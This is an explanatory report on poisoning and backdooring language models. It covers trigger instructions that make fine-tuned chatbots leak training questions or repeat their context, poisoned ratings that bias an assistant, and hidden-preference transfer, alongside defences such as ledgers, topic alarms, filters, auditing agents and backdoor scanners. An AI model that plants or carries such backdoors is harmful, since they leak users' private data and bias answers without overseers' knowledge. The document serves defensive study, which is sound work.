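A more recent attack works on chat models and requires only that the attacker can ask the fine-tuned model questions. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested an attack in which a dishonest publisher trains a model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a user question from its training data. A company then fine-tunes the released model on private examples. When the publisher gives the secret instruction to the company's chatbot, the chatbot repeats questions from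 the company's data instead of the publisher's.

This works because the publisher's training teaches the model to link the instruction to whatever questions it has learned. Fine-tuning replaces the questions but leaves the link in place. In the experiment, over 99% of the company's questions were absent from the publisher's data.

The researchers tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. In the best realistic case, they recovered 76.3% of the questions exactly. They recovered 94.9% when the attacker also knew every word that began a question. The next table gives results for the 7-billion-weight Qwen model on one dataset. The researchers ran MMLU, a general knowledge test, before the company's fine-tuning.

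| Base model | Request to the tuned model | Questions recovered exactly | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Plain-English request for training questions | 4.6% | 71.3 |
| Backdoor with a plain-English instruction | The secret instruction | 39.6% | 71.3 |
| Backdoor with a plain-English instruction | A paraphrase of it | 26.7% | 71.3 |
| Backdoor with a nonsense instruction | The secret instruction | 35.9% | 71.5 |
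| Backdoor with a nonsense instruction | Plain-English request for training questions | 6.2% | 71.5 |

A company that tested the model with plain English prompts would find the cruder backdoor but probably miss the nonsense one, since 6.2% is close to what a clean model leaks.

Training for more passes made extraction easier. Differential privacy reduced extraction but also made the model much less useful. The attack works only if fine-tuning trains the model to predict users' questions as well as the answers, which several popular training tools did by default. The shop could prevent the attack by training the model to predict only the answers, but an address that appears in an answer would still be at risk.

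The publisher also has to send many requests. The researchers drew 2,000 replies for each opening word, so trying 50 words would take 100,000 requests. The shop could notice that many near-identical messages if it checked its traffic.

Some developers merge models by combining their weights, which can also introduce the problem without any fine-tuning. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) describes a "phishing" model that makes the merged model respond to instructions to reveal private data.

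### A trigger that makes the model repeat its context

In the third kind of leak, the model reveals data from its context rather than from its training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poisoned documents were imitation chats in which a user's message ended with a trigger and the assistant repeated the message word for word. They then gave the models ordinary chat training on clean data, first with example answers and then with DPO.

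The backdoor survived both stages. The researchers measured how much of a message the model repeated, taking the best of ten tries. In models with more than a billion weights, the trigger extracted more text than a hand-written request for the prompt did from clean models. In the smallest model, it extracted slightly less. A backdoor meant to make the models obey harmful requests did not measurably survive the same training, so survival depends on the behaviour as well as the training. The later command backdoor of Hu and colleagues also survived reinforcement learning, but that doesn't show that context repetition would.

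The test is also easier than a real theft. The text the model repeated was in the same message as the trigger, so whoever typed it already knew it. An attacker wants the system prompt or a retrieved document, and the experiment didn't measure how often the model would repeat those. The experiment also doesn't show that a few hundred documents would be enough, because the team tried lower poisoning rates only with the gibberish backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the attacker had to supply about 100 million tokens.

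If the model did repeat everything in its context, the harm would depend on what the shop's program put there. With permission filtering, a customer who typed the trigger would see the shop's instructions and her own records. To reach someone else's records, an attacker would have to get the trigger into that person's context, perhaps in a document, and then get the reply out, as EchoLeak did with an image. *A Survey on Privacy Risks and Protection in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions related attacks that use triggers to extract private information from external document stores.

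### Why two passed tests can miss the leak

Suppose the shop plants canaries in its training data, finds that the model reveals little about them, and approves the model. A month later, the script trains the model on a new batch that includes an attacker's messages. The shop runs its usual quality test, sees unchanged scores, and releases the update. Both test results were correct, but the shop ran the canary test before the update, and the quality test doesn't measure leakage.

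The privacy test measured how much a model trained on only the honest data reveals about one customer's record. The quality test measured how well a model trained on both the honest data and the poison answers questions. The shop needed to know how much the model trained on both reveals about that record, which neither test measured. In the *Truth Serum* experiment, poisoning raised the average exposure of an unchanged secret by 4 bits.

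An early privacy test is even less useful with a tampered base model, because the company's data isn't in the model yet. A quality test is no better, as the MMLU scores above show.

The shop should therefore repeat the privacy test on each updated model, with fresh canaries in the new training batch. The canaries should look like real records, since an attacker may target one kind of text. Tramèr and colleagues warn that tests with typical canaries may underestimate the leakage that a small amount of poison can cause, and they suggest testing the worst case instead.

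Because the shop has the weights, it can make the model continue a customer's message instead of replying to one, and see whether a canary comes out. This can reveal that a model has memorised too much even if nobody knows the trigger. Zhang, Sun and colleagues used this method to study what their models had learned, and note that someone with only chat access can't use it. The method wouldn't detect a backdoor that makes the model repeat its context, because the leaked data was never in the weights.

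### Which assumptions are hard to meet

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* argues that attackers can rarely write to a victim's fine-tuning data, because companies usually train on carefully selected private data. This is probably true of a bank that fine-tunes on its own manuals, but it is false of the appliance shop, where any customer can add a conversation to the training set by giving it a thumbs-up, and of crowdsourced projects like those in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*.

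The attack works only if the victim chooses the tampered base model, so a well-known developer could do far more damage than a stranger, but would also risk its reputation. A stranger could upload an altered copy of a popular model under a similar name. The second *Privacy Backdoors* paper recommends that developers publish checksums, which work like the hashes for datasets. A checksum gives no protection if the original publisher planted the backdoor.

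For the context backdoor, the hard part is getting enough poisoned text past a supplier's filters to make up 0.1% of the pretraining data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues argue that Wikipedia alone might provide enough. It made up 4.3% of one open training set. Based on the earlier estimate of how much of a Wikipedia snapshot an attacker could poison, an attacker could control nearly 0.3% of the whole set, but that estimate ignored the limits on editing.

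In all of these experiments, researchers attacked models they had trained or altered themselves, so the results don't establish that anyone has stolen a company's data this way. A real theft could also be hard to recognise, because if a stranger got a customer's account number from the shop's assistant, the leak would look like ordinary memorisation. Retraining without the suspect examples could show whether someone had caused the leak, but only if the shop had kept the exact training data and a record of who supplied it.

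## How can a team monitor the pipelines that change its model?

The weights of the appliance shop's model don't show which ratings changed them. If the assistant starts to favour one repair firm or reveal account numbers, the shop can look for the cause only in its existing records. It therefore has to record where its training data comes from as the data arrives, and check each batch before the nightly script uses it.

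### Collection

The shop should save the account, time, question, answer and model version with each rating. The version matters because customers may rate a poisoned model's answers for days before anyone notices. If the shop then restores an earlier model but keeps those ratings, the next training run may teach it the same behaviour again.

*AI Data Security* (2025), the guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners, who include the US agencies CISA and NSA, recommends a signed, append-only ledger of changes to training data. One common design gives each entry a hash that also depends on the previous entry's hash:

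hₙ = hash(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone edits an old rating, its hash changes, and so does every later hash. An auditor who kept yesterday's last hash can see that it no longer matches the ledger. Under the guidance, each person should also sign their own revisions, and teams should abort a training run if the database fails its certificate check.

A ledger can show that nobody changed a rating after it arrived, but not that the rating was honest. Limiting the ratings used from each account helps more with dishonest ratings. The shop can let customers click as often as they like but train on at most two ratings per account on each topic each month. An attacker who wants 200 ratings on one topic in that month's training set would then need 100 accounts, and the shop can make those expensive by counting only accounts that have made a purchase.

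### Filtering by topic

Suppose the shop has grown and receives 20,000 ratings a day, 80% of them positive. One day a group submits 200 thumbs-up ratings that favour a repair firm, and these replace 200 ordinary ratings on other subjects. About 160 of the ordinary ratings would have been positive, so the day has only about 40 more thumbs-up than it would have had otherwise.

| | Ordinary day | Day of the attack |
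|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Positive | 16,000 (80.0%) | 16,040 (80.2%) |
| Ratings about repair firms | 10 | 210 |
| Positive ratings about repair firms | 8 (80%) | 208 (99%) |

Overall approval rises by 0.2 percentage points. It also varies by chance from day to day, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/20,000) ≈ 0.0028, or 0.28 points

where p is the usual approval rate and n the number of ratings. Chance alone would produce a rise of at least 0.2 points on about a quarter of ordinary days, so an alarm that caught this attack would go off constantly.

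The topic count is much more revealing. If ratings about repair firms arrive independently at an average of 10 a day, the daily count has a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, so 210 is 63 standard deviations above the average. Real counts vary more than this, but even if the standard deviation were ten times as large, 210 would still be about six standard deviations above the average.

The shop has about 2,000 topics of this size. If it set an alarm at 25 ratings a day for each, it would get a false alarm roughly every 11 days, and staff could easily check these. A group that added only 10 ratings a day would stay below the alarm, but after 20 days the topic would have 400 ratings, which is 14 standard deviations above the expected 200. The shop should therefore count over weeks as well as days.

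The result depends on how narrowly the shop defines its topics. If the program filed the 200 ratings under "dishwashers", which gets 4,000 ratings a day, they would increase the daily count by 5%, and the shop could mistake that for normal variation between days of the week.

A news story could bring in 200 honest customers, so a high count doesn't prove an attack. Staff should check how many accounts the ratings came from and how similar the questions are. The guidance recommends fuzzy matching and clustering to find near-duplicates. But many honest customers ask where their order is in almost the same words, so the shop needs to know how much duplication is normal for each topic.

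The 200 ratings are only 1% of the day's total, but poison at about that share worked in multiple-choice tests by Hillel and colleagues.

### Filtering by text

Filters that look for poison in the text have done poorly against attackers who write plausible examples. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested three anomaly detectors, which learn what normal text looks like and flag whatever fits it worst. The researchers set them to flag 2% of the data, and most versions found no poison at all. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where

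F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the filter flags. If a dataset held 200 poisoned examples and a filter with this score flagged 200 examples, it would catch about 76 of the poisoned ones, miss about 124 and remove about 124 clean examples.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested 11 filters against a harder attack. They had one model write short replies while secretly favouring a subject such as the United Kingdom, removed every reply with a detectable reference to it, and fine-tuned other models on the rest. As in subliminal learning, the tuned models picked up the preference, but here they did so even when they came from a different developer than the model that wrote the replies. None of the filters reliably stopped this, including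 one that rewrote every reply and a language model given an exact description of how the attack worked and what it promoted.

Simple filters, such as a check for unusually frequent words, stopped attacks that were more obvious, so they are still worth running. The hidden preference is less of a threat to the shop's ratings than these results may suggest, because in the main experiments every example was poisoned, and success depended on the poisoned share of the data rather than the number of poisoned examples. The risk is greater for a company that buys a whole set of model-written replies from someone else.

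### Training that tolerates bad ratings

Some training methods try to limit the damage from labels that are wrong. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* starts from what one reversed label does in DPO. Let Δ = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l), the gap that DPO tries to widen, and let ∇Δ be the direction in which the weights would have to move to widen it fastest. The correct label pushes the weights by

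β × σ(−βΔ) × ∇Δ

and the reversed label pushes them by

−β × σ(βΔ) × ∇Δ

Since σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1, the two pushes differ by β∇Δ. In a simplified model whose log-probability gaps are linear in the weights, ∇Δ stays constant during training, so a defender can calculate in advance how much reversing each comparison would matter. The proposed method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons whose reversal would matter most, then trains on the rest. A softer version keeps them but gives them less weight. In a real language model, however, ∇Δ changes during training. Trimming can also remove honest comparisons, and the defender has to guess K.

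Studies often test such methods against broad corruption rather than a targeted attack. *TPO* (2026) swaps the preferred and rejected answers in 10% to 40% of the training pairs, then measures average accuracy on clean comparisons. That average can hide a narrow attack, as it did in *Best-of-Venom*, so a good result on this kind of test wouldn't show that the shop's repair recommendations were safe.

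The shop can avoid ratings for questions with a checkable answer, such as the last day for a return. A program can compare the assistant's answer with the policy and assign the reward. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this kind of training uses no outside preference labels, so an attacker has nothing to falsify at that point. But it also cites a study that poisoned such training in a system where untrusted computers generated the answers. A program also can't easily score whether a reply was kind to an upset customer.

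### Finding out what a batch did

The most direct check on a new batch of training data is to train two copies of the same starting model, one with the batch and one without, and ask both the same questions. Suppose the copy trained with the batch recommends a certain repair firm in 50 of 100 answers, and the other copy recommends it in 20. The standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the 30-point gap is too large to be chance variation in the answers.

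The difference could still be chance variation in training, which was large for Hu and colleagues' command backdoor, so the shop should train several pairs of models. This is expensive, so the shop could save the comparison for weeks when a topic alarm has gone off.

If the batch is to blame, the shop also needs to know which examples in it caused the change. It can estimate this from gradients, the directions in which each example pushes the weights. When training takes a small step on example z with learning rate η, the loss on a test answer q changes by about

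−η × ∇L(z) · ∇L(q)

A large negative number means that z made the answer more likely. Adding up these numbers over every step that used z gives the example's score. In an attack that uses 200 ratings, each rating may have a low score, so the shop should also total the scores by account and topic. The estimate is rough and requires copies of the model saved during the run. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples would confirm whether they were responsible.

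### Tests the pipeline cannot change

The shop should test every new model on a fixed set of questions, stored where the nightly script can't train on them or change the expected answers. The questions have to cover the shop's own subjects, because scores on general benchmarks barely change with this kind of poisoning. In Hillel and colleagues' fake-news experiment, adding ordinary ratings had a small effect on the general knowledge score, while adding poisoned ones had none.

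A language model can also investigate a training run. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4 the fine-tuning data and the model before and after fine-tuning, and asked for a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight attacks meant to make a model harmful and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, with 20 audits of each. With all its tools, the auditor detected 56.2% of the attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%. When it could only question the two models, without seeing the data, it detected 1.4%.

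The 56.2% detection rate is fragile. It allows for a 1% false alarm rate, which is just one false alarm in the 100 audits of harmless jobs, and detection fell to 6.2% when none were allowed. A simpler set of tools that could not run code or summarise the whole dataset detected 45.3% with no false alarms, and may be the safer choice.

Even a reliable 1% rate would produce three or four false alarms a year for a shop that trains every night. If one batch in 100 were poisoned, only about 36% of alarms would be real:

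(0.01 × 0.562) / (0.01 × 0.562 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.36

That is good enough to choose which batches a person should review, but the shop would first have to test whether the auditor detects a subtle preference for a repair firm as well as it detects harmful answers.

### Scanning for backdoors

A scanner looks for backdoors in the finished model, which is useful if the shop downloaded its base model and has no access to the original training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe one they built at Microsoft. It relies on their finding that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well, and works in four steps:

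1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, so that the model writes out text resembling its training examples. It repeats this with 510 different settings.
2. It finds strings that recur in many of these outputs.
3. It tries each string as a trigger and looks for three signs: the model processes the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes unusually predictable, and its reply differs from the normal one.
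4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them clearly changes the model's answers.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but that sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

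Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier scanners on most of the fixed-sentence models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the attacker's output, while ICLScan checks how easily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its context.

| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83.3% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% |
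| Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |

BAIT's percentages fit groups of 7 and 13 models rather than 6 and 12, so its column may cover a slightly different set.

The fixed-sentence models all had the same trigger, but real attackers can choose others. The scanner's last step measures only whether replies become alike or code becomes less secure, so detecting a backdoor that favours a repair firm would require a new measure. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works best on fixed responses and needs the model's files, so a company that rents its model can't use it. Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several.

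A trigger is harder to find when it is a subject rather than a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model with a backdoor triggered by messages that showed an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model wrote unprompted was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. The test covered only the scanner's first step and used one setting rather than 510, but the result suggests that triggers with no fixed wording may be hard to find this way.

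Scanners can also raise false alarms when a company changes how it trains its models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that compares a model's fine-tuning changes with those of clean models. It wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers corrected for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. A company should recheck its alarm thresholds on clean models whenever it changes its training settings.

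A longer research programme had similarly mixed results. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) says that methods for reconstructing a trigger performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's test rounds, some of which used image models. These methods often need a lot of computing power and can struggle when several triggers lead to the same output.

### Release, use and rollback

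A staged release gives the new model to a small group of customers first, which limits how many people a bad update can affect. It doesn't replace the fixed tests. If 5% of customers get the new model, a topic that normally receives 10 ratings a day will receive one from that group every two days. And ratings can be misleading even in large numbers, as OpenAI found when trial users liked its sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

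After release, the shop should monitor what the assistant says as well as how customers rate it. A daily count of how often it recommends each repair firm would show a sudden rise for any one firm, even if nobody complained.

*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a way to check individual replies for active backdoors. Many services have a small, fast model propose the next words and a large model accept or reject them. If a backdoor is active in the large model, that model will usually reject more of the proposals. The method misses triggers that fail to activate the backdoor. It may also miss a backdoor that the small model has learned too, which could happen if the shop trained both models on the same ratings. Short, ordinary replies cause most of the false alarms. Normal acceptance rates depend on what customers ask, so the team needs to adjust the alarm threshold regularly.

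To roll back an update, the shop needs the earlier weights and the system prompt, settings and document store used with them. It should practise restoring all of these before it needs to do so quickly.

### Keeping records and deleting them

To trace a poisoned answer months later, the shop needs old conversations and the names of the accounts behind them. To limit disclosure, it should delete both. It can compromise in three ways:

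| What the shop keeps | What it can trace | What it could still expose |
|---|---|---|
| A code in place of each account number | All ratings from one account | Personal details in the messages, and the customer's identity if someone gets the key |
| Full records for a short time | Anything it notices before it deletes them | Everything, but only during that time |
| Daily totals for each topic | Unusual topics and dates, but not the ratings behind them | Little, unless a total covers only one or two people |

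The code should be generated with a secret key. If the shop only hashed its account numbers, anyone could hash every possible number and match the results. Under the GDPR, the coded records remain personal data for the shop because it holds the key. Changing the key every month would make customers harder to follow over time, but it would also make an attacker active for several months look like several people.

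Totals alone would have revealed the 200 ratings in the example, especially if they included the number of accounts, but the shop couldn't then have removed those ratings from its training data. The shop could reasonably keep full conversations for 30 days, coded records without the text for a year, and totals for longer. If it discovered a problem after six months, it could identify the accounts and training runs involved and restore a model from before those runs, but it couldn't reread the messages or remove only the bad ones and retrain.

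Entries in an append-only ledger can't be removed, which makes it harder to delete customers' data. *AI Data Security* recommends such a ledger only "where feasible" and accepts that teams may need to delete old material. The shop can largely avoid this problem by keeping the text outside the ledger and putting only a keyed hash of it inside, with a separate key for each customer. When a customer asks for deletion, the shop deletes her text and her key. The remaining hash keeps the chain intact, but without the key nobody can use it to test guesses about what she wrote.

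An attacker could also ask the shop to delete his data to hide what he did, since this would remove his ratings from the records but not their effect on the model's weights. The shop should therefore run its topic and account checks before it deletes an account's data. Saved models need a deletion date too, because restoring an old one could bring back details it memorised about a customer who has since asked the shop to delete her data.

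### What laws and guidance require

The EU AI Act has three rules on this subject, all for high-risk systems, which the shop's assistant would not normally be.

Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to deal with any such feedback loop. The rule applies even when there is no attacker, so it would cover a hiring system that learned from its own past rankings.

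Article 15(5) requires protection against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or pretrained components. It's unclear whether a customer who abuses a thumbs-up button counts as unauthorised, since the company invited him to click it. But he had no permission to change the model's outputs for other people, and a provider would be unwise to assume the article doesn't cover him.

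Article 72 of the Act requires providers to monitor a system throughout its life, under a documented plan, and to collect and analyse data on its performance. The Act doesn't set a false alarm rate or a limit on how many ratings one account may contribute, so each provider has to choose its own tests. The duties in Article 15 don't start until December 2027 at the earliest.

The 2025 guidance is more specific, but it is voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, to review it. Most of its advice on provenance and signatures would also suit the shop. Its suggestion to outnumber poisoned examples with clean ones now looks weak, because Souly and colleagues later found in experiments that extra clean data gave little protection.

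The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is also voluntary. It gives companies a common vocabulary for attacks and defences, such as cleaning training data and reconstructing triggers, but not a procedure. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Data Security within AI Environments* (2025) lists insecure annotation pipelines, the systems people use to label training data, as an emerging risk.

It is unclear how many companies monitor their feedback pipelines. Staufer and colleagues' figures on usage monitoring cover what customers can see of an agent's use, so a developer could score well without ever checking the ratings it uses for training.
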